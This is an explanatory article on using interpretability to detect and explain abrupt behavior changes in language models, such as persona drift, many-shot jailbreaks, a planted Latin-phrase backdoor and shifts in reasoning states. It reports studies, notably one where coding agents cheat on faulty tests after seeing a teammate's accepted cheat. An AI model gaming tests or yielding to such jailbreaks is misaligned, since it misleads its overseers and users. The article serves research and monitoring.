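# Detecting and explaining abrupt changes of behavior inside language models

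## What an abrupt change of behavior is, and where in a model to look for it

A large language model is a neural network that continues text. Developers train it first on a huge body of writing (pretraining) and then on examples and feedback that make it answer as a helpful assistant (post-training). It usually keeps to that role, but sometimes its behavior changes abruptly. Researchers can look for the cause using mechanistic interpretability, the study of the computations inside neural networks.

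Such changes come in several kinds. One is a shift of persona, the character that a model's answers express. *The Assistant Axis* (Lu, Gallagher and colleagues, 2026) describes a conversation in which the open model Qwen 3 32B at first hedged about whether it was conscious, and some turns later assured the user, whose family was worried, that they were "touching the edges of something real". Another kind is a switch to complying with requests the model would normally refuse, caused by an input called a jailbreak. When Lu and colleagues told three models to play characters likely to comply, the share of harmful answers rose from 0.5–4.5% to 65.3–88.5%, depending on the model.

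A backdoor is a conditional behavior that a model learns in training, and the trigger is the input that sets it off. *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (Kulumba, Antoun et al., 2026) studies Gaperon-8B, whose developers planted a harmless backdoor in which a three-word Latin phrase switches the output from English to French. With the phrase at the end of an English prompt, the model's scores for the next word favored French in 98% of cases, compared with 12% when the pieces of the phrase were in random order.

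Changes also happen within a single answer. Harrasse, Lan and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Fine-Tuning Induces Persistent Latent Policy States*, tracked the internal activity of a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model, tuned for step-by-step reasoning, as it worked through grade-school math problems. In a representative solution, the activity started in one cluster, passed through two others and ended in a compact final region.

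A regime is a pattern of behavior that a model keeps up over many tokens or turns, such as answering as an assistant, answering as some other character, or writing in French. (A token is the unit in which a model reads and writes, a word or a piece of one.) A switch is a change from one regime to another that is large compared with the change in input that caused it. Answering in French because the user asked for French is therefore not a switch. The change caused by the Latin phrase is one, because similar phrases have so little effect. For that reason, *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits* (2026), another study of the Gaperon models, compares the real triggers with ten fake Latin ones per language, matched in length and in tokens per word. The conversation about consciousness is a less clear case. The model plainly ended up in another regime, but the user pushed for many turns, and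 internal measurements changed gradually.

### Three meanings of "discrete"

People often call a switch in behavior "discrete", which can mean any of three claims that are easy to confuse. The weakest is that the output changes suddenly. The second is that a small change in the input is enough to cause the switch. The strongest is that the model is always in one of a few separate internal states, with nothing in between, and the switch is a jump from one state to another.

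A thermostat shows why the weaker claims do not establish the strongest. Suppose a room cools by a tenth of a degree per minute, and the furnace comes on whenever the reading is below 19 degrees. An observer who can see only the furnace sees a sudden change, and a drop of a tenth of a degree is enough to cause it. But the temperature that controls the furnace falls smoothly and has no separate states, so the jump comes from the threshold.

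Many real thermostats instead turn the furnace on at 19 degrees and off only at 21. At 20 degrees the furnace may be on or off, depending on which limit the room reached last. The current temperature is no longer enough to predict the output. The observer also needs to know a persistent setting with two possible values, which is a discrete internal state in the strong sense. To find this state, the observer has to compare cases with the same current input but different histories.

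Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, describe something close to the simple thermostat in a real model. They treat a prompt as evidence about which of two concepts applies: a target persona *c*, or everything else, *c′*. For a prompt *x*, Bayes' rule gives

$$\log\frac{p(c\mid x)}{p(c'\mid x)}=\log\frac{p(c)}{p(c')}+\log\frac{p(x\mid c)}{p(x\mid c')}$$

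The first term on the right is the model's leaning before it reads the prompt, and the second is the evidence in the prompt. Each further example of the persona's answers adds evidence, with diminishing returns, so the log-odds on the left grow smoothly. The probability of answering in the persona's manner follows an S-shaped curve (a sigmoid) as the log-odds grow, so equal steps in log-odds can change it by very different amounts. Going from −4 to −2 raises the probability from about 2% to 12%, while going from −1 to +1 raises it from about 27% to 73%.

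To test this, they gave Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct up to 128 questions, each answered as a given persona, such as a narcissist or a moral nihilist, would answer it. They then asked the model whether a new statement was something it would say. Many-shot jailbreaking uses the same setup, with a long run of bad examples that makes a model less likely to refuse. With more examples, the share of persona-like answers rose slowly, then steeply, then leveled off. The fitted formula's predictions had an average correlation of 0.98 with probabilities left out of the fit.

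So a sudden, sensitive change does not require a discrete internal state, but the result does not rule one out. The formula fits output probabilities, and a model that jumped between two internal states would produce the same averages if the chance of a jump rose along the same curve. Distinguishing these cases requires examining single runs or the model's internals.

### How a model computes a token

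Nearly all current language models are transformers, and *Where is the Mind?* (Beckmann and Butlin, 2026) briefly explains how they work. An embedding matrix turns each token of the text into a vector, which is a list of numbers (4,096 in Gaperon-8B). The vector then goes through a stack of layers (32 in the same model). Each layer contains a set of attention heads and a multi-layer perceptron (MLP), and both read the vector and add their results to it.

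This running vector is the residual stream. Its value for one token at one layer is an activation. Because every part adds to the stream, the activation at any depth equals the original embedding plus everything the earlier parts have written. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, call this view central to mechanistic interpretability, since it lets a researcher ask how much each part contributed. (A rescaling step between layers makes the sum slightly less clean than it sounds.)

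Attention heads carry information from one token to another. For every token, each head computes a key, which indexes the information there, and a value, which is the information itself, and the program stores both. At a later token, the head computes a query, compares it with the stored keys and adds the values from the best-matching positions to the current residual stream. Heads can't use information from later tokens, so only the last position has access to the whole text. By Beckmann and Butlin's count, a prediction at token 101 in Llama 3 70B draws on 64,000 such links between tokens.

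MLPs work on one position at a time. In the text "Michael Jordan plays", an attention head brings information about "Michael" to the position of "Jordan", where MLPs combine the two names and retrieve what the network has learned about the player. Another head then passes the result to "plays", where the model predicts "basketball".

After the last layer, a final matrix turns the vector at the last position into logits, one score for every token in the vocabulary. A standard formula converts these scores into probabilities. The program then draws one token at random according to those probabilities, a step called sampling. It appends the new token to the text and repeats the procedure with the same weights.

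A model's weights stay fixed during a conversation, so whatever sustains a regime must be in the text so far or in the stored keys and values. The same model can rebuild those keys and values almost exactly from the text alone. If a transformer has a persistent hidden state, it is a pattern in activations that the model recreates token after token.

Sampling itself also produces jumps. A small shift in probabilities can change which token comes out, and every later token then depends on that one. *Blink of an eye* (2025) develops a theory of "critical windows", short stretches of generation in which some feature of the whole output is settled. The theory covers jailbreaks in which the first few tokens of the answer determine whether the attack succeeds. In one simplified example, which treats solving a math problem as a random walk, the width of the window does not depend on the length of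 the walk. The theory also suggests training on examples of corrections, so that an answer with a harmful opening can still end safely. These stylized models establish only a possibility. But that possibility makes it harder to infer a hidden state from a sudden change, since the text already written may be enough to sustain the new regime.

### Tools for reading and changing activations

A direction is a fixed vector in the space of activations, and a projection measures how far an activation lies along it. Researchers often compute a direction by averaging the activations over two contrasting sets of text, such as harmful and harmless requests, and subtracting one average from the other. A probe is a small classifier, usually linear, trained to predict some property from activations, such as whether the text is French or English.

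Single neurons are poor units for interpreting a model because one neuron often responds to several unrelated things. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is an auxiliary network that learns to rebuild each activation from a few directions out of a very large set. Each direction is called an SAE feature. Many features have an obvious meaning, but Barez and colleagues warn that many may also be illusory or play no causal part in what the model does.

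Other tools change the computation. Steering, for example, adds a multiple of a direction to the activations while the model runs. When Lu and colleagues steered Qwen 3 32B away from its default assistant character and told it that it was a debugger, its answer to "What is your name?" changed from Qwen to Alex Carter, a software developer with over a decade of experience.

Ablation means removing a direction, feature or component and seeing what gets worse. *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits* removes attention heads and measures how much less probable the expected continuation becomes. Activation patching means copying an activation from one run of the model into another. A researcher runs the model on a prompt with a trigger that switches the output to French, then on a corrupted version of that prompt. The researcher then repeats the corrupted run, replacing a single activation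 with the one from the intact run. If the output returns to French, that activation carried something the switch depends on.

Of the two groups of tools, detectors respond when the switch occurs, and causal handles change the behavior when a researcher alters them. A probe can detect a property very accurately even if the output does not depend on that property at all, so a high probe score alone is weak evidence that the property causes the behavior.

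### Three candidate explanations

The simplest candidate is a direction, meaning one fixed vector. As the activation moves along it past a certain point, the behavior changes abruptly, as with the simple thermostat. Researchers have reported such directions for refusal and for the default assistant character. This explanation is attractive partly because a single direction is easy to measure and alter. However, Barez and colleagues point out that a direction that can steer refusal may be only one of several representations of refusal, spread over different layers and components.

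A second candidate is a circuit, which is a set of attention heads, MLPs or features, and the connections between them, that together produce the behavior. Kulumba and colleagues explain their Latin trigger this way. A circuit explains more than a direction does because it also covers how the input triggers the change. However, a regime by definition lasts for many tokens, and according to Barez and colleagues, most current methods find the circuit behind only one.

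The remaining candidate is a hidden state that persists, like the on-off setting of the two-limit thermostat. Harrasse and colleagues say such a state would have to last over time, govern how later activations develop, and be identifiable from the activations. (They call the hidden state itself a "regime", so their use of the word already assumes the strong claim.) Evidence from personas is mixed. Lu and colleagues found that the user's latest message explained 53% to 77% of the variation in how assistant-like the next answer was internally, but only about 10% of the variation in how far it had moved since the previous answer. The model's position depended more on the latest message than on its previous position. That looks like the simple thermostat, though a user's latest message itself depends on the conversation before it.

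An experiment by Beckmann and Butlin favors carry-over. They took a conversation in which Qwen 3 32B had left its assistant character and altered the stored keys and values from the model's own earlier answers, leaving the text unchanged. When asked ten times who it was, the unaltered model called itself a "ghost in the machine" every time, and the altered one called itself a "language model" every time. Past activations evidently affect the current persona. The experiment is small and preliminary, and it shows that something persists but not that personas are separate states, since what the model carries forward could still vary by degree. Beckmann and Butlin lean toward the view that there are separate regions that a model tends to settle into and resists leaving, rather than a smooth continuum of characters.

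Several of these candidates could be involved in the same change. For example, a circuit could detect a trigger and write along a direction, and attention heads at later tokens could read the stored result and so maintain the regime.

Deciding between them takes several steps. The investigator first measures how abrupt the change is by varying the input in small steps and recording how far the behavior moves. The investigator then locates the layers, positions and directions that differ between the two regimes, and intervenes on them to test whether any of them controls the behavior. These steps assume that someone has already seen the switch happen. If the trigger is unknown, the investigator has to search for it. Anything found to track the switch can then be used in a monitor, which is a probe or other classifier with a threshold that raises an alarm while the model is in use. Finally,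 the investigator validates the monitor on cases unlike those used to build it, including harmless ones that might set it off.

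## Measuring how abrupt the change is

To measure how abruptly behavior changes, an investigator needs an input they can increase in small steps, such as the number of examples in a prompt, the number of turns in a conversation or the strength of steering. They collect many answers at each level, then plot the share that show the new behavior against the level. The crossing point is the level where the share passes 50%, and a steeper curve around that point means a more abrupt change.

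Many-shot jailbreaking supplied a well-known early curve. In 2024, Anil, Durmus and colleagues, in *Many-shot Jailbreaking*, filled the prompt of Anthropic's Claude 2.0 with made-up dialogues in which an assistant went along with harmful requests. Five dialogues had no effect, while 256 worked consistently. They also recorded the log-probability of a harmful answer, which changes even while such answers are too rare to turn up in a sample. With *n* dialogues in the prompt, its average followed a power law, where *C*, *α* and *K* are constants:

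$$-\mathbb{E}[\log P(\text{harmful answer})]=Cn^{-\alpha}+K$$

Suppose the probability of a harmful answer rises from one in a million to one in ten thousand. Harmful answers are now a hundred times as likely, but a sample of a hundred answers will almost certainly contain none. Someone who only counts harmful answers will see none for a long time and then a sudden increase.

### How many levels and how many samples

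Measuring behavior at only two levels, such as 5 and 256 examples, can't distinguish an abrupt change from a gradual one. Bigelow and colleagues used 25 levels between 0 and 128 examples, with every whole number up to 8 and then increasingly wide steps. That spacing makes sense if early examples matter most.

The number of answers per level matters as much, because a model can answer the same prompt differently each time. In *The Instability of Safety*, Larsen (2025) gave 876 harmful requests to four open models of 7 to 12 billion parameters. Each model answered each request 20 times, using five random seeds at each of four temperatures (settings for how random the sampling is). Depending on the model, 18% to 28% of the requests got more than one kind of answer, such as a refusal on one try and a partial answer on another. So if an investigator collects only one answer per level, and the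 model refuses at four examples but complies at five, the difference may be due to chance.

For Llama 3.1 8B at temperature 1.0, a single answer matched the verdict from many samples 90.3% of the time, and three answers brought the match to about 95%. But that is the accuracy of a verdict on one prompt, and a curve needs a share at every level. The standard error of a share *p* estimated from *n* independent answers is

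$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

The standard error is largest at *p* = 0.5, which is where the crossing point lies. It is 22 percentage points there for 5 answers, 9 for 32 and 5 for 100.

If the behavior fits into one token, you can measure its probability without sampling. Bigelow and colleagues asked yes-or-no questions and read the probabilities of "Yes" and "No" directly from the logits. This method doesn't work for a behavior that shows only over a paragraph or a whole conversation.

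### A formula for the crossing point

The Bayesian account from the previous section splits the log-odds of a persona into the model's initial leaning and the evidence in the prompt. Bigelow and colleagues turn this into a formula with two inputs, the number of examples *N* and the steering strength *m*.

Take the evidence first. Every example answer in the prompt fits the target persona *c*, so the examples count nothing against *c*, and each one counts equally against the alternative *c′*. For an ideal reasoner, the evidence would therefore grow in proportion to *N*. Language models get less out of each further example. If the contribution of the *n*th example shrinks as a power law, *A* *n*<sup>−*α*</sup> with *α* between 0 and 1, the total is

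$$\sum_{n=1}^{N}A\,n^{-\alpha}\approx\frac{A}{1-\alpha}N^{1-\alpha}=\gamma N^{1-\alpha}$$

For steering, the formula rests on an assumption: that the log-odds are a linear function of the activation *v*, so that some fixed vector *w* gives them as *w·v* plus a constant. Steering replaces *v* with *v* + *md*, where *d* is the direction for the persona (a later section explains how researchers compute it). The log-odds then change by *m*(*w·d*), or *am* for short. This amount is the same for every prompt, so steering acts like a change in the model's initial leaning. Adding everything up gives

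$$\log\frac{p(c\mid x)}{p(c'\mid x)}=a\,m+b+\gamma N^{1-\alpha}$$

where *b* is the leaning with no steering and no examples. The persona becomes the likelier of the two when the right-hand side passes zero, at

$$N^*=\left[-\frac{a\,m+b}{\gamma}\right]^{1/(1-\alpha)}$$

If *am* + *b* is already positive, the model favors the persona without any examples and there is no crossing to find. (An earlier formula in the paper has the signs reversed, which would make examples count against the persona. The equation above is the one they fitted.)

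The following invented example compares no steering with a push of *am* = 1, using *b* = −6, *γ* = 1.5 and *α* = 0.5.

| Examples | Probability of persona, no steering | With *am* = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.2% | 0.7% |
| 4 | 5% | 12% |
| 16 | 50% | 73% |
| 36 | 95% | 98% |

The crossing is at 16 examples without steering and at about 11 with it. The steering vector is applied at the same strength in every row, but its effect is barely visible with no examples, while at 16 examples it adds 23 points. An investigator who tested the vector only on an empty prompt would probably dismiss it.

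How abrupt a curve looks also depends on its horizontal axis. Here the model goes from 10% to 90% between about 6 and about 30 examples, and the curve never gains more than about 5 points per example. Plots of many-shot learning usually have an axis that doubles at each step. On that axis, the same rise takes little more than two steps and looks sudden. It's better to report the slope in points per example than to rely on the shape of the plot.

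### Where the formula holds

The test covered five personas (psychopathic, Machiavellian, narcissistic and two kinds of nihilist) and three models of 7 to 9 billion parameters: Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen-2.5-7B and Gemma-2-9B. For each pairing of model and persona, Bigelow and colleagues combined the 25 numbers of examples with 29 steering strengths and averaged over 100 random sequences of examples, which gave 725 values. They fitted the four constants to these values, leaving out a few neighboring steering strengths at a time and predicting the missing values from the rest. The correlation was 0.98 in Llama and Qwen and 0.97 in Gemma. For the crossing points, it was 0.97 in Llama and Gemma and 0.91 in Qwen. A revision of March 2026 added Llama-3.1-70B, where the correlation was 0.98 and a few examples were enough to bring the persona out.

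I would put more weight on the crossing points than on the overall fit, because

 many of the 725 values lie on the flat top of the curve, where almost any S-shaped formula would do well. The test also has a gap. It left out steering strengths but never numbers of examples, so it shows that someone who has whole curves at some strengths can predict the crossing at others. Forecasting a switch at 100 examples from the first ten would be a different and harder task.

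The formula also does not always hold. Steering had no clear effect on another model, phi-4-mini-instruct. In Llama-3.1-8B, the S-shaped response held for strengths between −3 and 3 for the three malevolent personas, but only between −1.5 and 1.5 for the nihilists. Beyond some strength, the answers drifted to an even split between "Yes" and "No", regardless of how many examples the prompt contained. The formula also compares one persona with everything else, but a real model may have several personas to move between.

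Ordinary text is harder still, because its sentences carry widely varying amounts of evidence. In *Stories in Space*, Bigelow, Sarfati and colleagues (2026) had a model rate how happy or sad a story was after every sentence, and the ratings rose and fell with the plot. They consider such changes much harder to model directly because the evidence is so uneven. A plot of behavior against the number of conversation turns will probably be rougher than one made from lists of examples.

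Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau (2026), in *Towards Understanding Steering Strength*, found much the same curve and the same problem at high strength. They steered models toward concepts such as joy and evil, sampled 32 answers to each of 12 prompts at every strength, and had another model judge whether the concept was present. The share of answers containing the concept mostly followed an S-shaped curve. In some cases it did not, because punctuation became the most likely next token and the text became incoherent. They also prove that as the strength grows without limit, the output stops depending on the prompt. A sudden change at high strength may therefore be a breakdown, so the investigator has to check that the answers still make sense. Tracking a single word can also mislead, because the probability of most words related to the concept rose, peaked and then fell, even where the concept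 as a whole kept becoming more likely.

Some behaviors show no switch. *Tracing Moral Foundations* found a nearly straight-line response

*Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* (2026) steered Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct along directions for five kinds of moral concern. For each, a straight line relating steering strength to its effect accounted for at least 90% of the variation. The relationship could still be S-shaped over a wider range, since the middle of an S is almost straight, and Bigelow and colleagues also saw roughly linear effects at strengths between −1 and 1.

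### Jumps that come from the scoring

Greedy decoding, which always picks the most likely token, can make a gradual change look abrupt. In the invented example, the probability of the persona is 45% at 15 examples and 55% at 17, but with greedy decoding the measured share of in-character answers jumps from 0% to 100%.

A pass/fail judge does the same to longer answers. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a treatise on the theory of deep learning, gives the general form. If *Z* is a score that changes smoothly and *τ* is the pass mark, the investigator records only

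$$A=\mathbb{P}\{Z>\tau\}$$

which can shoot up as *Z* drifts past *τ*.

The argument became well known in a debate about larger models rather than longer prompts. Some abilities seemed to appear suddenly as models grew. *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, 2023) traced many of these jumps to the scoring. If an answer counts only when all of its *L* tokens are right, and each is right with probability *p*, the score is roughly *p*<sup>*L*</sup>. For five tokens, raising *p* from 0.6 to 0.9 lifts the score from 8% to 59%. On BIG-Bench, a large collection of tests, over 92% of the claimed jumps appeared under two measures, both all-or-nothing.

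In Larsen's data, a judge's categories can greatly affect the measured refusal rate. When asked 20 times for copyrighted content, Llama 3.1 8B refused twice, complied seven times and gave a partial answer 11 times. With only two categories, the compliance rate would be 35% if partial answers counted as refusals and 90% if they counted as compliance. Judges also disagree with one another. Larsen found that 32% of requests to Llama 3.1 8B got mixed verdicts when Llama 3.1 70B was the judge, and 27.3% did when Claude 3.5 Haiku was the judge.

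The remedy is to record a graded measure, ideally the log-odds, alongside the pass/fail one. In the belief model, the log-odds never jump, even when the probability curve is very steep. A jump in the log-odds would therefore be much better evidence of an abrupt change inside the language model than a steep probability curve.

### Switches that averages hide

Averaging produces the opposite error by making abrupt changes look gradual. If a hundred prompts each switch completely when given one more example, but at different points spread between 5 and 50 examples, their average changes gradually. Bigelow and colleagues note that their formula suits averages better than raw data, so their smooth curves don't rule out sharp switches in single conversations.

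One solution is to measure each case from its own threshold. *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models* (2026) does this for SAE features in Llama-3.3-70B, because a steering strength that made the output gibberish with one feature was too weak with another. An investigator can likewise line up the curves for separate prompts at their crossing points before averaging them.

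Another method is to look at the spread of results near the crossing. Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, trained small models on addition from hundreds of random seeds and tested them on longer numbers than they had seen in training. At many sizes the models fell into two groups, one that could do the task and one that mostly couldn't. As size increased, the average result rose fairly smoothly, while the most common result jumped. A researcher who trained only one model per size could have found either a steady climb or a sudden jump, depending on the seed.

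The two groups remained when Zhao and colleagues replaced all-or-nothing accuracy with a continuous measure of error, so the result is also a reply to Schaeffer and colleagues. Zhao and colleagues found the same split in 80 copies of Qwen2.5-0.5B that they partly reset and then retrained on a mixture including multiple-choice questions. For these copies, a statistical test rejected the hypothesis that the results, again on a continuous measure, had a single peak (p < 0.001).

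Their results concern training runs, but the same check works for prompts and answers. At a level where the average is 50%, the investigator draws a histogram of the individual scores. A single hump in the middle means the answers are mixtures, while two humps at the ends mean each answer belongs clearly to one regime or the other. Two humps in the output don't establish that the model has two internal states. Testing for those requires other methods, such as switching dynamical systems, which fit a different rule of change to each hidden state.

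### From 7% to 94%

One of the largest recorded shifts comes from experiments that measured almost only behavior. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, gave programming problems to AI agents, which are models that use tools to carry out a task. One of the tests for each problem was wrong, so no correct program could pass it. Vaid told the agents not to write code to fit the tests, and to stop and explain if they couldn't finish the task as specified. When agents running OpenAI's gpt-5.6-luna worked alone, 7% cheated. The rate was 94% among agents that saw a teammate's cheat marked as accepted in a shared file, and 4% among those that saw only honest work there.

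Vaid then varied the number of accepted cheats in the file. The first one raised the rate of cheating from 44% to 96% in gpt-5.6-luna, from 9% to 86% in gpt-4.1 and from 17% to 58% in gpt-5.6-terra. With three accepted cheats, the rates were 100%, 94% and 68%, respectively. The first cheat raised gpt-4.1's log-odds of cheating by about 4.1, and the next two together added only 0.9, which fits diminishing returns. But the number of cheats can't be varied between zero and one, so this experiment can't distinguish a steep slope from a true step. Changing the text around the cheat allows smaller adjustments. When Vaid added one line saying that an audit had reversed the acceptance, copying fell from 96% to 68%.

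The starting level was 44%, against 7% for agents working alone, and one sentence in the instructions can make that much difference. When Vaid told lone agents that code passing the visible tests would count as accepted, 30 of 68 cheated with no example to copy. Without that sentence, and with an empty file, 4 of 68 team agents cheated. If a comparison changes both the file and the instructions, part of the effect attributed to the file is due to the instructions.

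The shift also depends on the model. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases in which it saw an accepted cheat. In gpt-5.6-luna, the effect carried over to a second problem. When agents were given that problem and an empty file in the same conversation, 70% of those that had seen an accepted cheat cheated, compared with 32% of those that had started with an empty file. When a new agent took over with only the first agent's notes, 39% cheated. The cheating evidently persisted mostly because of what was in the conversation itself.

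Vaid looked inside only one model, the much smaller Llama-3.1-8B, using a probe for statements that cheating was allowed. The scale ran from 0 for working alone to 1 for being told that cheating was permitted. An accepted cheat scored 0.49 and the same cheat without a label scored 0.35, but the confidence intervals overlap. A probe reading from Llama also can't explain why gpt-5.6-luna went from 7% to 94%.

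## Testing whether the model has separate hidden states

Researchers test whether two kinds of answer reflect two internal states by tracking the model's activations over time and checking whether they move between a few separate states or along a continuous path.

The main tool is the switching dynamical system, a statistical model in which a hidden variable determines which of several rules governs how the system changes at each moment. Harrasse and colleagues used it to compare base models with versions trained for step-by-step reasoning.

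### Fitting the states

The method splits each written solution into sentences and takes one activation per sentence, from its last token at a chosen layer. An activation contains thousands of numbers, so a small network called an encoder compresses it into a short vector *z*. The encoder is trained to give similar vectors to neighboring sentences of a solution, and different vectors to distant sentences and sentences from different problems.

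The hidden state *s* takes one of *K* values, and each value has its own linear rule for getting from one sentence to the next:

$$z_{t+1}=A_{s_t}z_t+b_{s_t}+\varepsilon_t$$

The matrix *A* stretches and rotates the current vector, *b* adds a constant push, and *ε* is noise. A transition matrix gives the probability of moving from each state to each other state, and its diagonal holds the probabilities of staying put. (In the stricter usage of *On the Identifiability of Regime-Switching Models with Multi-Lag Dependencies* (2026), *z* is hidden too. When *z* comes straight from the data, as here, the model is a Markov switching model.)

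The states are hidden, so the model is fitted with expectation-maximization, which alternates between two steps. First, the program uses its current estimate of the rules to calculate the probability of each state at each sentence. It then refits each rule by regression, weighting each sentence by the probability of the corresponding state, and updates the transition matrix. Harrasse and colleagues repeat this 50 times. The probabilities at each sentence depend on the whole solution, including later sentences, so a monitor running during use couldn't compute them in the same way.

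Extra states nearly always improve the fit. To choose *K*, they minimize the Bayesian information criterion (BIC), which charges for every parameter:

$$\mathrm{BIC}=-2\log L+p\log N$$

Here *L* is the likelihood of the data under the fitted model, *p* is the number of free parameters, and *N* is the number of observations. If *z* has 10 dimensions, each additional state adds 165 parameters plus its entries in the transition matrix.

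### What changed with reasoning training

Harrasse and colleagues studied four pairs of models on four benchmarks: GSM8K and SVAMP (math word problems), MATH-500 (harder math) and MMLU-Pro (questions from many subjects). If the chance of staying in a state is *p* at each sentence, the average stay is 1/(1 − *p*) sentences. The table gives averages over the benchmarks, with the base model first. The last column weights states by how often they occur.

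| Model pair | Chance of staying | Average stay, in sentences | States in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-8B | 0.70 → 0.82 | 3.3 → 5.6 | 4.6 → 4.7 |
| Qwen-1.5B | 0.78 → 0.79 | 4.5 → 4.8 | 2.6 → 5.3 |
| Qwen-14B | 0.78 → 0.77 | 4.5 → 4.3 | 3.0 → 5.8 |
| Qwen-32B | 0.74 → 0.79 | 3.8 → 4.8 | 5.3 → 5.6 |

Despite the paper's title, persistence fell in 4 of the 16 combinations of model pair and benchmark. It also fell during training when Harrasse and colleagues themselves fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on 100,000 reasoning traces.

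The raw comparison somewhat understates how persistent the reasoning models' states are, because labels repeat less often by chance when there are more states. Randomly assigned labels would repeat a third of the time with three equally common states and a sixth of the time with six. Harrasse and colleagues also compared the models with the number of states *K* fixed at 5, using only GSM8K problems that both models in a pair had solved. The chance of staying in the same state was higher in the reasoning model, at 0.90 versus 0.71 for Qwen-14B and 0.69 versus 0.56 for Qwen-1.5B. This comparison is better evidence of greater persistence than the averages in the table.

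They consider the most consistent change to be in the transitions, which became more "differentiated" in all four pairs. They measure this by the average distance between a row of the transition matrix and a row of equal probabilities. If each move to another state has a probability below 1/*K*, that distance is exactly *p* − 1/*K*, where *p* is the chance of staying in the same state and *K* is the number of states. Putting the table's numbers into this formula reproduces all eight reported averages to within 0.02. The measure therefore adds almost no information beyond *p* and *K*.

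Using several states instead of a single linear rule improved prediction modestly. On GSM8K and MATH-500, it raised *R*², the share of variation in the next *z* that the fitted model predicts, by 0.035 to 0.116. In all six comparisons, the gain was smaller in the reasoning model than in the base model (for Llama-8B on GSM8K, 0.039 compared with 0.088). If reasoning training made the states more separate, we would expect a larger gain in the reasoning model.

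The states correspond to recognizable stages of reasoning. Another language model labeled each sentence by its role in the solution, and in Qwen-1.5B a single state included 78% of the sentences that handled uncertainty and 68% of those that checked earlier work. But a reader can see these stages in the text, and the experiments did not test for states that correspond to refusing, adopting a persona or obeying a trigger.

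### A smooth path that passes the controls

To test whether the states depend on the order of events, Harrasse and colleagues shuffled the sentences of each solution and fitted the model again. For the Qwen-14B reasoning model on GSM8K, the average stay in a state fell from 8.0 sentences to 3.0, and the gain over a single rule fell from +0.061 to −0.349. The gain turned negative in all 12 cases they list for GSM8K and MATH-500. In the label-swap test, they kept the fitted rules but swapped the states they were assigned to. Predictions became much worse for every model and benchmark.

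Both results rule out arbitrary labels. Neither rules out a smooth path that the method has cut into convenient segments. Consider a single number that always follows one rule:

$$z_{t+1}=z_t+0.5\,z_t(1-z_t)$$

Starting from 0.02, the value climbs slowly, then quickly, and levels off near 1. There is no hidden state, but near 0 the rule is almost the same as multiplying by 1.5, and near 1 it is almost the same as halving the remaining distance to 1. A two-state fit would therefore find a "growing" state followed by a "settling" state, each lasting several steps. Shuffling would destroy this pattern. Swapping the labels would also make the predictions much worse. For example, the true next value after 0.9 is 0.945, while the settling rule gives 0.95 and the growing rule gives 1.35.

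Swapping the labels changes only the fitted model. The language model's activations and output stay the same, so the test can't show that the states cause anything.

Some of the persistence comes from the encoder, which learns to put neighboring sentences together. When Harrasse and colleagues trained it on random pairs of non-neighboring sentences from the same solution, the reasoning model was still more likely than the base model to stay in the same state in all 12 settings. But for the Qwen-14B base model on GSM8K, the chance of staying fell from 0.74 to 0.50, which shortens the average stay from almost four sentences to two. Principal component analysis, which compresses data by keeping the directions in which they vary most, gave much less persistent states. The durations in the table therefore depend on the compression method as well as the language model.

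Their transplant experiment did alter a language model. Every 20 tokens, a program matched the base model's activation to the nearest state of the reasoning model, looked up the most likely next state and pushed the activation accordingly. The test used only problems that the base model had failed in all eight attempts. With the pushes, it solved 22% to 60% of them at least once in eight new attempts, depending on the model and benchmark.

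The baseline is zero because the test includes only problems that the base model failed eight times in a row. If the model has a 10% chance of solving a problem on each attempt, it will fail eight times in a row 43% of the time. It then has a 57% chance of solving the problem at least once in the next eight attempts, even without pushes to its activations. A fair baseline needs eight fresh attempts without pushes and another eight with random pushes of the same size. Even a real improvement would show only that pushing activations this way helps, not that the model has separate hidden states, since steering along a continuous direction can also improve results.

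### Why BIC finds too many states

Ecologists face the same problem when they infer an animal's behavior from its movements. In *Selecting the Number of States in Hidden Markov Models*, Pohle, Langrock and colleagues (2017) simulated an animal with two states, roughly foraging and traveling. BIC chose two states in all 100 runs when the fitted model was correct, but three states in 95 runs when the average step length drifted within each state and the model left out that drift. In six of the seven such mismatches they tried, BIC chose too many states at least 70% of the time. The extra states made up for whatever the model had omitted. According to *Improved order selection method for hidden Markov models* (2024), using BIC to count hidden Markov states also has no theoretical justification yet.

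A switching model of activations allows for some correlation within a state, because each state has a linear rule. It doesn't allow for curvature within a state, and there is no reason to expect a transformer's activations to follow linear rules. The number of states that BIC selects may just be the number of linear pieces needed to approximate a curve.

Harrasse and colleagues prove that too large a *K* also makes persistence meaningless. If a state with a 0.9 chance of staying is replaced with two identical copies, and the process is equally likely to enter either one at each step, the model fits exactly as well, but the chance of staying in the same copy is 0.45. The average stay drops from 10 sentences to fewer than two, and no data could show which description is right.

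### A better rival than one straight rule

In *A Statistical Physics of Language Model Reasoning*, Carson and Reisizadeh (2025) fitted a similar model to about 40,000 sentence-to-sentence steps in the final-layer activations of eight language models. They used principal component analysis to keep 40 dimensions, which held about half the variance. On held-out solutions, the four-state model had an *R*² of 0.68, compared with 0.51 for a single linear rule. When both models used the same 40 dimensions, the scores were 0.74 and 0.58.

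That is a larger gain than Harrasse and colleagues found, but Carson and Reisizadeh first dropped the smallest movements from the data, which could make the remaining path look more abrupt. They also describe four states as a practical approximation to a more complicated pattern.

Another of their experiments more closely resembles an unsafe switch. Llama-2-70B and Gemma-7B-IT reasoned for about 50 sentences on subjects such as vaccination, while prompts inserted at preset points promoted a false claim. A diagnostic question at every step measured how much the model accepted the claim. The scores tended to stay near 0 or rise sharply toward 1. A statistical model with three hidden states predicted the final verdict 88% of the time for Llama and 85% for Gemma.

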